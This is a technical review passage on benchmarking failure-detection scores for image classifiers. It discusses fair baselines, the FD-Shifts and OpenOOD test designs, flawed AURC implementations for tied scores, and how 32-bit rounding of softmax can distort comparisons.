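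*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) similarly reports that SelectiveNet, which trains a classifier and a selection score together, did better at various coverages when softmax replaced its own selection score. But on ImageNet, the paper's new method used only its learned score and clearly beat both SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers with softmax.

*Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) changes only the training and keeps the top softmax probability as the score, so that a gain from training can't be mistaken for a gain from a better score.

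### Holding the classifier constant

The choice of network can affect results far more than the choice of score. In FD-Shifts, Mahalanobis distance ran on a vision transformer (ViT), a large network already trained on ImageNet, because its published results relied on one. The other methods ran on smaller convolutional networks. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 21.4 (lower is better), while softmax had 70.2 on the convolutional network and 14.2 on a ViT. The apparent advantage of Mahalanobis distance came from the ViT's higher accuracy, which was 91.6% against 75.1% for the convolutional network. Jaeger and colleagues therefore ran the simple scores on both kinds of network.

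The training recipe also matters, because one that is identical for every method can still put the softmax baseline at a disadvantage. FD-Shifts used the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation for all methods on a given dataset, and it left out label smoothing, a popular technique that moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others and tends to raise accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that label smoothing consistently makes softmax worse at separating right from wrong predictions, across a range of large tasks and networks. Label smoothing holds down the largest logit more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which damages the ranking of predictions by confidence. Xia and colleagues also show that normalising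 the logits after training recovers the lost performance.

Regularisation, which covers techniques that stop a network from memorising its training data, is harder to equalise. Monte Carlo dropout needs one of these techniques, dropout, but other methods may do better without it. FD-Shifts let each of those other methods use whichever setting did better on validation images. On CIFAR-100, this meant no dropout for softmax and dropout for ConfidNet. Requiring dropout for every method would have made the softmax baseline much weaker, since its AURC rose from 70.2 to 77.4 on what appears to be the dropout-trained network.

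Researchers also have to decide how much to tune each method. FD-Shifts tuned on 1,000 images set aside from the test set. For softmax on the convolutional networks, it only compared training with and without dropout. For Deep Gamblers, it also tried at least four values of the hyperparameter o, and seven on CIFAR-100. The extra tuning favoured Deep Gamblers, so it can't explain why softmax won.

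Later benchmarks usually fix the budget for training and tuning each method. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) allows each trainable method up to 100 tuning trials and 3.2 million trainable parameters. *Tri-Info* (2026), a study of failure prediction for robots, tunes every method separately on the original data, then keeps the chosen hyperparameters unchanged under new conditions. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, uses 50 tuning trials for each trained method and averages over five random seeds. It also scores only the answers for which every method produced a confidence value. Without that rule, a method that crashed on a few awkward cases would be tested on an easier set than the others.

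Even when every method gets the same number of tuning trials, researchers still have to choose which metric to tune for. In preliminary experiments for *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, tuning only for AUROC often produced very poorly calibrated scores. The researchers wanted both high AUROC and good calibration, so they tuned for a combination of the two.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison under such controls. It covers 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables, with a shared architecture for each dataset and 20 tuning trials for each training objective. An ensemble with averaged softmax scores ranked first at every coverage tested, and the ensemble and plain softmax had the two lowest average error rates. But between 8 and 14 methods were statistically tied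 at the top, so the results are better evidence that softmax is a sensible default than that the other methods are bad. The tuning may also have helped softmax, because the researchers chose each method's settings by classification accuracy, provided that the method came close to its target coverage. This does little for a method whose main strength is ranking its errors.

### ConfidNet against averaged dropout

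FD-Shifts compared ConfidNet with averaged dropout softmax on ordinary test images, with these results.

| Dataset | Measure | ConfidNet | Averaged dropout softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| | Failure AUROC | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| | AURC × 1,000 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| | Failure AUROC | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| | AURC × 1,000 | 5.32 | 5.23 |

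The original ConfidNet paper reported that ConfidNet had a better failure AUROC than averaged dropout on both datasets, and FD-Shifts confirmed this. But on CIFAR-100, averaging over dropout runs gave about 200 fewer errors in 9,000 test images, which more than made up for its weaker ranking.

The accuracies and failure AUROCs in the table imply an AUGRC (also multiplied by 1,000) of about 57 for ConfidNet and 53 for averaged dropout on CIFAR-100. The order is the same as under AURC, so AURC's extra weight on confident errors doesn't explain the ranking. The CIFAR-10 result is much less convincing, because the difference in accuracy is about 18 images and the AURC gap of 0.09 is too small to support much of a conclusion.

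Jaeger and colleagues report softmax results for a CIFAR-100 network with the same 73.3% accuracy, apparently the one that ConfidNet used. Softmax had a failure AUROC of 87.3% and an AURC of 77.4 on it, so ConfidNet was clearly the better score for that classifier. A hospital that had bought a classifier and couldn't change it might reasonably choose ConfidNet. If it could also choose the classifier, averaged dropout would be better, though it would need 50 runs per scan. Even plain softmax on a network trained without dropout would do slightly better than ConfidNet, with an AURC of 70.2 from a single run.

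### Reproducing the published results

Researchers who reimplement a competing method can weaken it by accident. Jaeger and colleagues therefore compared their versions with the published results and explained each change. The AUROC figures below measure how well a score separates images of the training classes from images of new classes.

| Method and test | Published result | FD-Shifts result |
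|---|---|---|
| Deep Gamblers, CIFAR-10, error at full coverage | 6.12% | 4.94% |
| Deep Gamblers, CIFAR-10, error at 75% coverage | 0.52% | 0.43% |
| Softmax, unseen digits in SVHN, AUROC | 88.6 plain, 96.0 with improved training | 94.0 |
| Maximum logit, same test, AUROC | 97.1 with improved training | 94.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance, trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC | 95.5 | 91.1 on average, 95.2 in the best run |

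The Deep Gamblers result is reassuring about the implementation, but it is little evidence about the confidence score. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better accuracy. The error rate fell by 19% at full coverage, where it depends only on the classifier, and by a similar 17% at 75% coverage, which fits that explanation.

The SVHN results show how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a new method's advantage. The paper that proposed the maximum logit score reported 88.6 for plain softmax and 97.1 for its own score with improved training, a lead of 8.5 points. It also reported 96.0 for softmax with the improved training, which cuts the lead to 1.1 points, so most of the original gap came from training. In FD-Shifts, which used some of the improvements for both scores, the lead was 0.3 points.

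The difficulty with Mahalanobis distance was the large variation between runs. When Jaeger and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the new classes, five runs had a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Softmax averaged 89.0 on the same test, only about two points below Mahalanobis distance. The published 95.5 is close to the result from their run with the highest accuracy, but the original paper doesn't state the number of runs or how the reported one was chosen. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 swapped, the standard deviation was 0.3 points and the average was within half a point of the published figure.

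Jaeger and colleagues left the OpenHybrid method out of the FD-Shifts benchmark because they couldn't reproduce its results, even with the original code. This was probably fairer than ranking a version that might be broken, but it means FD-Shifts provides no evidence on how OpenHybrid compares with the other methods.

### The case against a common recipe

Developers choose a network, a learning-rate schedule and a stopping rule that suit their method. A benchmark replaces these with its own, which can put the method at a disadvantage. For example, a shared learning-rate schedule slightly lowered the AUROC of DeVries and Taylor's method for spotting new classes, from 97.0 to 96.5, on one pair of datasets, although it improved the results on all the others.

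ConfidNet's developers used 5,000 held-out images to choose the best point to stop each stage of training. Jaeger and colleagues had only 1,000 validation images, and this rule gave them very erratic results. They dropped it and kept the final version of the network, which worked better.

They reply that the methods did about as well as in their original papers, or better. This is good evidence that the implementations weren't broken, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a better recipe also improves the softmax baseline. A method can therefore beat its own published result and still do worse relative to softmax than it did before.

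The checks also cover only datasets that the original papers used. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, ConfidNet had an AURC of 143 and softmax had 62.3, even though their classifiers were almost equally accurate. FD-Shifts trained ConfidNet's extra layers for 5 passes through the iWildCam images and fine-tuned them for 3 more, compared with 200 and 20 on CIFAR. The iWildCam training set is about two and a half times as large as CIFAR's, which makes up for only a small part of the difference. ConfidNet may work badly on these photographs, or the extra layers may have needed more training, but it is hard to tell which without a published iWildCam result to compare against.

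Testing each method in both its original set-up and the shared one would settle many of these doubts, but would take roughly double the work. The objection is also weaker for a method that its developers present as generally useful, because prospective users would want to know if it works only with one schedule and one network.

### Weak baselines in recent work

*How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) examined 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that the baseline softmax scores can look "broken" on some of them until researchers make a simple adjustment to the outputs. It argues that researchers should make such adjustments before comparing how well classifiers detect their own errors.

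Even careful studies can tune softmax less than its competitors. *RAT* (2025) chose settings for each confidence score by AURC on a validation set. It tried 12 sizes of a small change to the input image for softmax, and the same 12 sizes with each of 15 temperatures (180 settings) for ODIN. ODIN is essentially softmax with a temperature and a small change to the image, so if it wins such a comparison, the result mostly measures the value of tuning the temperature.

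Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied scores that test whether a prediction survives small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. They observe that arguments for such scores seldom include a comparison with the softmax confidence they are supposed to improve on. They compared the two in 201 evaluations. On unaltered test data, their consistency score was worse than softmax on average for every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen features, its failure AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

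They also have a convincing explanation. A small change to the image can flip the predicted label only if the gap between the two largest logits is at most √2 times the size of the resulting change in the logits. The original run already gives this gap, so consistency can add information only if the logits change more for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same gap. On clean images they barely did, and the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, hardly better than chance. Consistency did help where the original confidence was misleading, as with noisy images and deliberate attacks.

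A good method can outperform softmax in a fair test. *ViLU* (2025) used 13 datasets to test confidence scores for CLIP, a model that labels images by comparing them with text descriptions. A simple softmax score over those comparisons beat two more complicated post-hoc methods, Doctor and Rel-U. Three more expressive methods, including the study's own, beat the softmax score. But one of them, LVU, did worse than softmax when the task was matching images with captions instead of choosing among class names.

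## Test data: which failures a method is asked to catch

The choice of test images can determine which confidence score performs best, even with a good metric and well-tuned baselines. Softmax is hard to beat on blurred photographs, but a score based on feature distances may do better when the photographs show something that is not among the classifier's classes. FD-Shifts therefore tests each method on several kinds of failure and reports a separate result for each.

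### The failure sources in FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the failure sources with their imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears.

| Failure source | Example | Where FD-Shifts gets the images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error on familiar data | A typical bear that the classifier labels "ape" | Held-out images from all six collections |
| Corruption | A bear photograph with added blur or noise | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
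| Unseen subclass or site | An ape of a kind absent from the training data | BREEDS, two WILDS collections, CIFAR-100 in broad classes |
| New class near the training task | A meerkat | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 swapped; held-out classes of SVHN and iWildCam |
| New class far from the training task | A house number | SVHN, CIFAR and TinyImageNet images shown to a classifier trained for another task |

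Only in the last two rows is every prediction a failure.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ordinary test uses the 9,000 official test images that were not used for tuning. The corrupted test sets contain 10,000 images altered by 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, for a total of 750,000 images per dataset.

BREEDS regroups ImageNet classes under 13 broad headings such as "garment" and "equipment". A classifier learns to predict the heading from some of the narrower classes and is tested on others. CIFAR-100 allows a similar test because its 100 classes form 20 groups of five. Jaeger and colleagues held out one random class per group and trained a classifier to predict the group from the remaining classes. They dropped one of the two vehicle groups because the two overlapped in meaning.

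WILDS is a set of benchmarks built around shifts that occur in real use. FD-Shifts uses two of its datasets. In iWildCam, the test photographs come from new camera sites, and in Camelyon17, the test tissue slides come from a new hospital. For the new-class tests on iWildCam and SVHN, FD-Shifts holds out a random 40% of the classes, chosen again for each of five training runs.

Some of these labels are doubtful. Among the most confident errors in the CIFAR-100 subclass test, Jaeger and colleagues found pictures containing both fish and people, for which both answers are valid. The vision transformer had also already trained on ImageNet, the source of the images in BREEDS and TinyImageNet, so it had probably seen many of the supposedly unseen subclasses and classes.

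### Softmax against Mahalanobis distance

Jaeger and colleagues reported at a 2023 conference that the softmax baselines, with or without dropout averaging, were the best or close to the best on every ordinary test set and every shift except new classes. The table illustrates this pattern by comparing plain softmax with Mahalanobis distance, the leading OOD method at the time, on the vision transformer. Accuracy is the same for both scores in each row. AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

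| Test | Softmax AURC | Mahalanobis AURC | Softmax failure AUROC | Mahalanobis failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 105 | 159 | 78.2% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.77 | 16.0 | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 images | 192 | 185 | 97.2% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, TinyImageNet images | 208 | 185 | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, SVHN images | 404 | 410 | 98.8% | 97.6% |

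AURC values from different rows are not comparable, because they depend on how many test images are failures. The SVHN test adds 26,032 failures, all images of house numbers, to about 8,900 correct CIFAR-10 predictions. Even a perfect confidence score would have an AURC of about 397 on this test, so softmax at 404 is close to perfect. TinyImageNet adds only 10,000 failures, which lowers the best possible AURC to about 175. Softmax is about 33 above that minimum and Mahalanobis distance about 10, so its advantage over softmax is larger than it first looks.

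In Jaeger and colleagues' results, OOD methods seem to have helped mainly on new classes, and how much they helped depended on the dataset as well as on how far the new classes were from the training classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that these methods lead on far new classes and that their superiority mostly disappears on near ones. But of the nine scores they ran on the transformer, Mahalanobis distance had the best AURC on three of the four near tests (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in both directions, and unseen digits in SVHN). It had the worst on the fourth, unseen animals in iWildCam, at 360 against 267 for softmax. It also lost to softmax on two far tests, both with SVHN images as the new classes.

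The result for softmax is also a little generous, because it uses the better of two baselines, picked after seeing the scores, while someone building a system would have to choose one in advance. On the transformer, dropout averaging slightly improved AURC on most ordinary test sets, but at new iWildCam sites it worsened it from 70.6 to 145. Among the learned scores, ConfidNet beat both softmax baselines on Camelyon17, at both familiar and new hospitals, but not on iWildCam.

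### What later work has changed

Research on detecting new classes has advanced considerably since FD-Shifts. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) followed the FD-Shifts protocol with 22 scores, several of them newer than FD-Shifts. It reports groups of scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one, which is more cautious than naming a single best method.

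For ordinary errors, the leading scores were mostly those computed from class probabilities, including softmax, on both convolutional networks and transformers. For new classes on convolutional networks, maximum logit and a related score called energy led when the new images were fairly similar to the training data. Scores based on the geometry of the network's features did better as the images became less similar. For new classes on transformers, the leading scores were mostly those that measure how badly the main patterns in the training features reconstruct a new image's features.

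A later version of Mahalanobis distance, which first rescales every feature vector to the same length, beat the original in 93% of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparisons on convolutional networks and 61% of those on transformers. It rarely reached the leading group on the small datasets, but on ImageNet it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, against 6% for the original. The 2023 figures therefore probably understate how well distance-based methods can perform on new classes.

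Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would suit a network from the geometry of its training features alone. This worked when they moved from one convolutional network to another. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of scores did about as well as a predicted shortlist of the same length, so choosing a new-class detector still requires testing.

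Their shifted images all come from new classes, so they don't retest the FD-Shifts finding on corruptions and unseen subclasses. Shin and Kim provide better evidence on covariate shifts. They tested larger networks on ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions, on photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and on artistic renditions such as drawings. Averaged over 77 conditions, softmax had a failure AUROC of 0.854 on a vision transformer, while Mahalanobis distance had 0.423, worse than chance. On a modern convolutional network, the gap was much smaller (0.853 against 0.807).

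The paper's own method, CANARY, combines softmax with feature distance and scored 0.855 and 0.858 on the same two networks. So a method can now beat softmax across many covariate shifts, but by less than one percentage point on average, even on the weakest of the three networks with full results in the paper. CANARY cannot catch an error when the image's features look typical of the wrong class, because the distance is then small.

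Adding a feature distance to softmax can also make failure detection worse. *ShiftGuard* tested this on ordinary CIFAR-10 errors, without shifted images. Failure AUROC was 0.923 for softmax alone, 0.822 for a simple distance to the average features of the predicted class, and 0.881 for a combination of softmax, entropy and this distance. These results come from one training run with a deliberately crude distance, but they fit the FD-Shifts result for familiar data.

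### Outlier labels, failure labels and the errors in between

An outlier label records where an image came from, while a failure label records whether the classifier got it wrong. The two labels match for images of new classes. They differ for familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, and every new-class test contains some of these unless someone removes them.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a test contains ten familiar images, of which the classifier gets eight right and two wrong, and two outliers. Score A ranks the eight correct predictions first, then the outliers, then the two errors. Score B ranks the two errors first, then seven correct predictions, an outlier, the remaining correct prediction and the other outlier.

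| Way of testing | AUROC of score A | AUROC of score B |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier label, all 12 images | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Outlier label, familiar errors removed | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Failure label, all 12 images | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Score A is perfect for accepting only correct predictions, but the standard OOD test ranks score B higher because the two errors count as inliers.

FD-Shifts removes ordinary errors from its new-class tests, as in the second row. If Jaeger and colleagues had used the failure label on everything, a method could have done well on a new-class test by catching ordinary errors, which FD-Shifts already tests separately. The drawback is that score B looks almost as good as score A in the second row. Only the ordinary test shows that B can't catch ordinary errors, so the two results have to be read together.

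Classifier accuracy still has a small effect on AURC after errors on familiar classes are removed. A classifier that makes more of these errors has fewer correct predictions left, so outliers make up a larger share of the test and AURC gets worse. On CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, correct predictions make up 40.3% of the remaining images for the convolutional network and 45.2% for the much more accurate transformer.

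Removing errors on ordinary images from the test changes the ranking of methods most when the classifier makes many such errors. Jaeger and colleagues ranked their scores by AUROC with and without these errors. On iWildCam, the classifiers get roughly a quarter of ordinary images wrong. When the test used that dataset's unseen animals, removing the errors moved the abstention output of Deep Gamblers from first to eighth of 12 scores on the convolutional network. On the transformer, predictive entropy rose from seventh to first of nine, while the dropout-averaged maximum logit fell from first to eighth. On CIFAR-10, where the classifiers make few errors, no score moved by more than two places.

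Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use the same rule and compare outliers only with correctly classified familiar images.

### OpenOOD and the full-spectrum test

OpenOOD, the main shared benchmark for OOD detection, keeps the outlier label and groups the new-class images into near and far sets. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended the benchmark from small datasets to ImageNet, where it tested nearly 40 methods and combinations of them. According to Li and colleagues, the project's most consistent finding is that no method is best on every measure. Its public leaderboard ranks methods by how well they spot outliers, so it can't be read as a ranking of how well they catch errors.

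For a CIFAR-100 classifier, OpenOOD counts CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. FD-Shifts, however, counts TinyImageNet as far. A good result on TinyImageNet would therefore be evidence that a method detects near data under OpenOOD's labels, but far data under those of FD-Shifts.

Jaeger and colleagues object to the word "near" because a blurred photograph of a familiar class is even nearer to the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier replace OpenOOD's two groups with three, based on distances between datasets measured with CLIP. House numbers fall in the middle group for CIFAR classifiers. For a CIFAR-100 transformer, eight scores tied for the lead on far images under the two-group split. With three groups, one score led in the middle group and two others led in the far group, differences that did not show up with two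 groups.

OpenOOD also cleans its data more thoroughly than FD-Shifts. For CIFAR-100, it removes 2,502 overlapping images from the near sets. FD-Shifts kept all 10,000 TinyImageNet test images, although some show breeds of cat and dog, which are both CIFAR-10 classes. If the classifier correctly labels a tabby "cat", FD-Shifts counts the prediction as a failure and penalises a confident score. Some of softmax's deficit on TinyImageNet may come from such cases.

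*OpenOOD v1.5* added a full-spectrum test, in which corrupted and otherwise altered images of familiar classes count as inliers. This is a sensible response to the complaint that OOD tests ignore covariate shift, since a detector that rejects every blurred photograph would be of little use. But these images count as inliers even when the classifier mislabels them, so the test penalizes a detector for rejecting some images that a failure-detection benchmark would reward it for rejecting.

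| Image | Standard OOD test | Full-spectrum OOD test | FD-Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, classified correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Familiar, classified wrongly | Accept | Accept | Reject, but left out of new-class tests |
| Corrupted, classified correctly | Not tested | Accept | Accept |
| Corrupted, classified wrongly | Not tested | Accept | Reject |
| New class | Reject | Reject | Reject |

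The fourth row can determine whether a method does well or badly. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared methods that adjust a network's internal activations before scoring, and a version of ASH did best in full-spectrum tests on ImageNet. Shin and Kim tested ASH on altered ImageNet photographs using the failure label, and it matched or beat softmax in only one of 385 conditions. Of those conditions, 77 used ResNet-50, a convolutional network of the general type that such methods were designed for.

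Benchmark designers also partly choose which classes count as new. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) built tests from ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scene photographs. They labeled each class familiar or new based on how similar its meaning was to the training classes. Different similarity measures produced different benchmarks, and the measured performance of the detection methods changed with them.

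### Comparing classifiers instead of scores

*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) mainly compares classifiers, but also compares confidence scores. It tests 525 public ImageNet classifiers on new classes at several levels of difficulty, which avoids having to divide the images into just two groups.

Some of the transformers detected new classes better than any other model. Knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, consistently helped. The best version of CLIP, which had no training specific to the ImageNet classes, did better than 96% of the other models. Classifiers that were more accurate, or that ranked their own errors better, also tended to detect new classes better.

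This last finding suggests that much of the progress in detecting new classes could come from better classifiers, without a new score. But higher accuracy doesn't always improve detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a later comparison by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training recipes. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gained accuracy by blending training images.

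Galil and colleagues' results are most useful to someone choosing a network. Someone who already has a network and needs a score for it would learn more from FD-Shifts or OpenOOD.

### Two thresholds in one test

The two-score system that Li and colleagues propose accepts a prediction only if the outlier score and the confidence score both reach their thresholds. Their first metric, DS-F1 (the DS stands for "double scoring"), uses these quantities:

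precision = correct familiar predictions accepted ÷ all predictions accepted

recall = correct familiar predictions accepted ÷ all familiar images

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. For example, a test might have 100 familiar images and some outliers. If a system accepts 80 predictions and 70 of them are correct, precision is 70/80 = 0.875, recall is 70/100 = 0.70 and F1 is 0.78. Recall is measured over all familiar images, including those the classifier gets wrong, so an inaccurate classifier cannot reach a high DS-F1.

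The second metric, DS-AURC, adapts the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of familiar images accepted, and selective risk counts both accepted errors and accepted outliers. When many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk. The table's last column shows DS-AURC, and the others show ordinary AURC on the same mixed test, all multiplied by 1,000.

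| Classifier and outliers | Softmax alone | Mahalanobis alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 203 | 340 | 202 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 368 | 465 | 355 |
| ImageNet, near | 241 | 252 | 226 |
| ImageNet, far | 98 | 99 | 77 |

Mahalanobis distance was worse than softmax in every row when used alone, yet on ImageNet it was the most useful second score tested. This is good evidence that the two scores catch different failures. FD-Shifts would not show this, because it tests one score at a time.

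Both metrics use thresholds tuned on the test data, so Li and colleagues also ran a more realistic check on CIFAR-100. They chose thresholds on validation data with CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, then tested with handwritten digits instead. Adding an outlier score to softmax raised F1 from 24.4 to 26.0, a gain of 1.6 points. With thresholds chosen on the test data, it had raised F1 from 27.2 to 31.9, a gain of 4.7 points. The researchers also tuned each method's settings with some outliers, whereas FD-Shifts tuned only on familiar images.

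### The case for a separate OOD task

There are good reasons to keep testing OOD detection separately, even where a classifier is involved.

Outliers and doubtful predictions may need different responses. If a scan classifier gives "pneumonia" and "clear" similar scores, a doctor can reread the scan and the system can stay as it is. If a hospital starts to see scans of a disease that is missing from the list of classes, every prediction on those scans will be wrong until someone changes the list. The hospital cannot tell from a single low score which of these has happened.

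An outlier label also stays the same when the classifier changes, so researchers can clean a set of new-class images once and use it for every network, as OpenOOD does. They have to recompute failure labels for each network.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that some families of scores perform best on ordinary errors and others on new classes, so a single score is likely to be a compromise. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after getting better results with two scores.

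Still, a separate outlier detector helps less when the outliers look much like the training data, and a hospital usually can't know in advance which kind of outliers to expect. The detector also adds a second threshold, which the hospital has to set without examples of the images that matter most.

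## Code, numerical precision and saved outputs

Two groups can test the same confidence score on the same images, with the same classifier and metric, and still report different numbers. This can happen because a metric's formula leaves some details to whoever writes the code, such as how to handle predictions with equal scores. Equal scores are common in failure detection because computers round the most confident predictions to exactly 1.

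### Two flawed versions of AURC

A threshold cannot separate tied predictions. If three predictions have a score of 1.0, a threshold of 1.0 accepts all three and any higher threshold accepts none. Jaeger and colleagues based their AURC code on two public implementations and found that both mishandled ties.

The first, by Geifman and colleagues, accepted tied predictions one at a time, in arbitrary order, and recorded a selective risk after each. Suppose a classifier makes four predictions. Three have a score of 1.0, and one of them is wrong. The fourth has a score of 0.6 and is right. If the code takes the wrong prediction first, the selective risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, with a mean of 0.521. If it takes the wrong prediction third, the risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, with a mean of 0.146. The means differ only because the rows in the file are in a different order.

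The second implementation, by ConfidNet's developers, Corbière and colleagues, recorded points only at real thresholds but gave the curve no proper endpoint. In the example, one threshold accepts all four predictions, with a risk of 1/4, and the next accepts three, with a risk of 1/3. No threshold gives a coverage between zero and 75%, and the code treated the risk there as zero. This favours any score that gives many predictions the same top value. A score that gave every prediction the same value would have an area close to zero, the best possible, even though it does not rank the predictions.

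Jaeger and colleagues keep the points at real thresholds and extend the last risk back to zero coverage.

| How the code treats the tie | AURC of the four predictions |
|---|---|
| One at a time, wrong prediction first | 0.521 |
| One at a time, wrong prediction second | 0.271 |
| One at a time, wrong prediction third | 0.146 |
| Average over all orders of the tied predictions | 0.3125 |
| Real thresholds, no endpoint | 0.073 |
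| Real thresholds, last risk extended to zero coverage | 0.323 |

The corrected listing printed in their paper still has a small error: it records each point one prediction too late, after removing the first member of a tied group. On the four predictions, it returns 0.115 if the wrong prediction is the first of the three to be removed and 0.302 otherwise. An offset of one image hardly matters with thousands of images, but the error is a good reason to test metric code on an example small enough to check by hand.

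Papers from 2026 differ in how they handle this. *ShiftGuard* takes a plain average of the selective risks and assigns a tied group the risk expected if its members were randomly ordered. In the example, this gives 0.3125, slightly below the 0.323 from joining the points with straight lines.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* largely avoids the problem because its main confidence score is the distance between a logit and the decision threshold. That distance never passes through a function that levels off at 1, so exact ties should be rare. Adding a saliency measure to the transformer's confidence score lowered AURC by at most 0.004 where the change was statistically significant, on values between 0.35 and 0.52. A difference that small is meaningful only if both scores went through the same code.

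AUGRC is less sensitive to the order of ties because it gives the most confident errors less extra weight. In the four-prediction example, reordering the tie changes the trapezoidal AUGRC from 0.219 to 0.094. Traub and colleagues derive the weight of each error assuming that no two scores are equal, and say that the formula with ties is more complicated but very similar.

### When softmax rounds to 1

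Most ties at exactly 1.0 come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of binary digits, usually 32, and the largest number below 1 that fits in this format is about 0.99999994. With two classes, the top softmax probability is

1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

where d is the gap between the two logits. At a gap of 18, the probability is about 0.000000015 short of 1, so 32-bit arithmetic stores it as 1. At a gap of 30, it is less than a ten-trillionth short of 1, and the computer stores 1 again. The network was much surer of the second prediction, but the two now have the same score. This rounding begins at a gap of about 8 with 16 bits, 17 with 32 bits and 37 with 64 bits.

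Jaeger and colleagues found the problem by accident when they tried storing logits with 16 bits to save disk space, as their study produced terabytes of output. The softmax baseline became much worse at ranking errors. When they went back to 32 bits, the default, they found that a large share of the transformer's confidence scores still rounded to 1.

| Classifier and test images | Bits | Share of predictions rounded to 1 | Failure AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
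|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 92.2% | 69.3% | 7.61 |
| | 32 | 81.8% | 85.9% | 3.48 |
| | 64 | 1.9% | 94.9% | 0.95 |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 16 | 80.2% | 72.7% | 11.4 |
| | 32 | 52.6% | 88.9% | 4.56 |
| | 64 | 0.4% | 94.4% | 1.89 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 41.5% | 92.0% | 8.35 |
| | 32 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 5.62 |
| | 64 | 0.0% | 93.7% | 5.62 |

This rounding can reverse a comparison between methods. Mahalanobis distance does not use softmax, so it is unaffected, and its AURC for the transformer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 1.48. Softmax is clearly better at 64 bits, with an AURC of 0.95, but at the default 32 bits its AURC is 3.48, which makes it look more than twice as bad as Mahalanobis distance. Jaeger and colleagues warn that the problem affects any softmax baseline on a vision transformer, including those in published work on outlier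 detection.

Rounding harms the transformer's results more than the convolutional network's because the transformer is more accurate and more confident. But rounding does no harm if nearly all the predictions whose confidence rounds to 1 are correct. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, confidence rounded to 1 for 14.5% of the transformer's predictions at 32 bits, and the failure AUROC was 96.4%, the same as at 64 bits.

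One easy remedy is to convert the logits to 64 bits before applying softmax, as FD-Shifts does. Another is to divide the logits by a temperature above 1 first. A temperature of 2 reduces a gap of 30 to 15, and 32-bit arithmetic can represent the resulting probability as distinct from 1. The second remedy has a slight drawback, because temperature scaling can itself reorder some predictions.

Either step has to come before softmax. Converting saved probabilities to 64 bits doesn't restore the lost order. Subtracting them from 1 to get an error score, as *ShiftGuard* does with its softmax score, doesn't restore it either. A group that kept only 32-bit probabilities would have to run the network again to recover the order.

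Rounding also makes faulty AURC code much more harmful. At 32 bits, about 7,400 of the transformer's 9,000 CIFAR-10 predictions tie for the highest confidence score. Code that steps through ties one at a time would give a result that depends heavily on where the errors among those 7,400 appear in the file.

### What FD-Shifts releases and how to add a score

The FD-Shifts repository contains code for the datasets, baseline methods and metrics. The paper lists the training settings for each dataset, including the learning rate, batch size and number of training passes. It also lists the settings chosen for each method using validation images.

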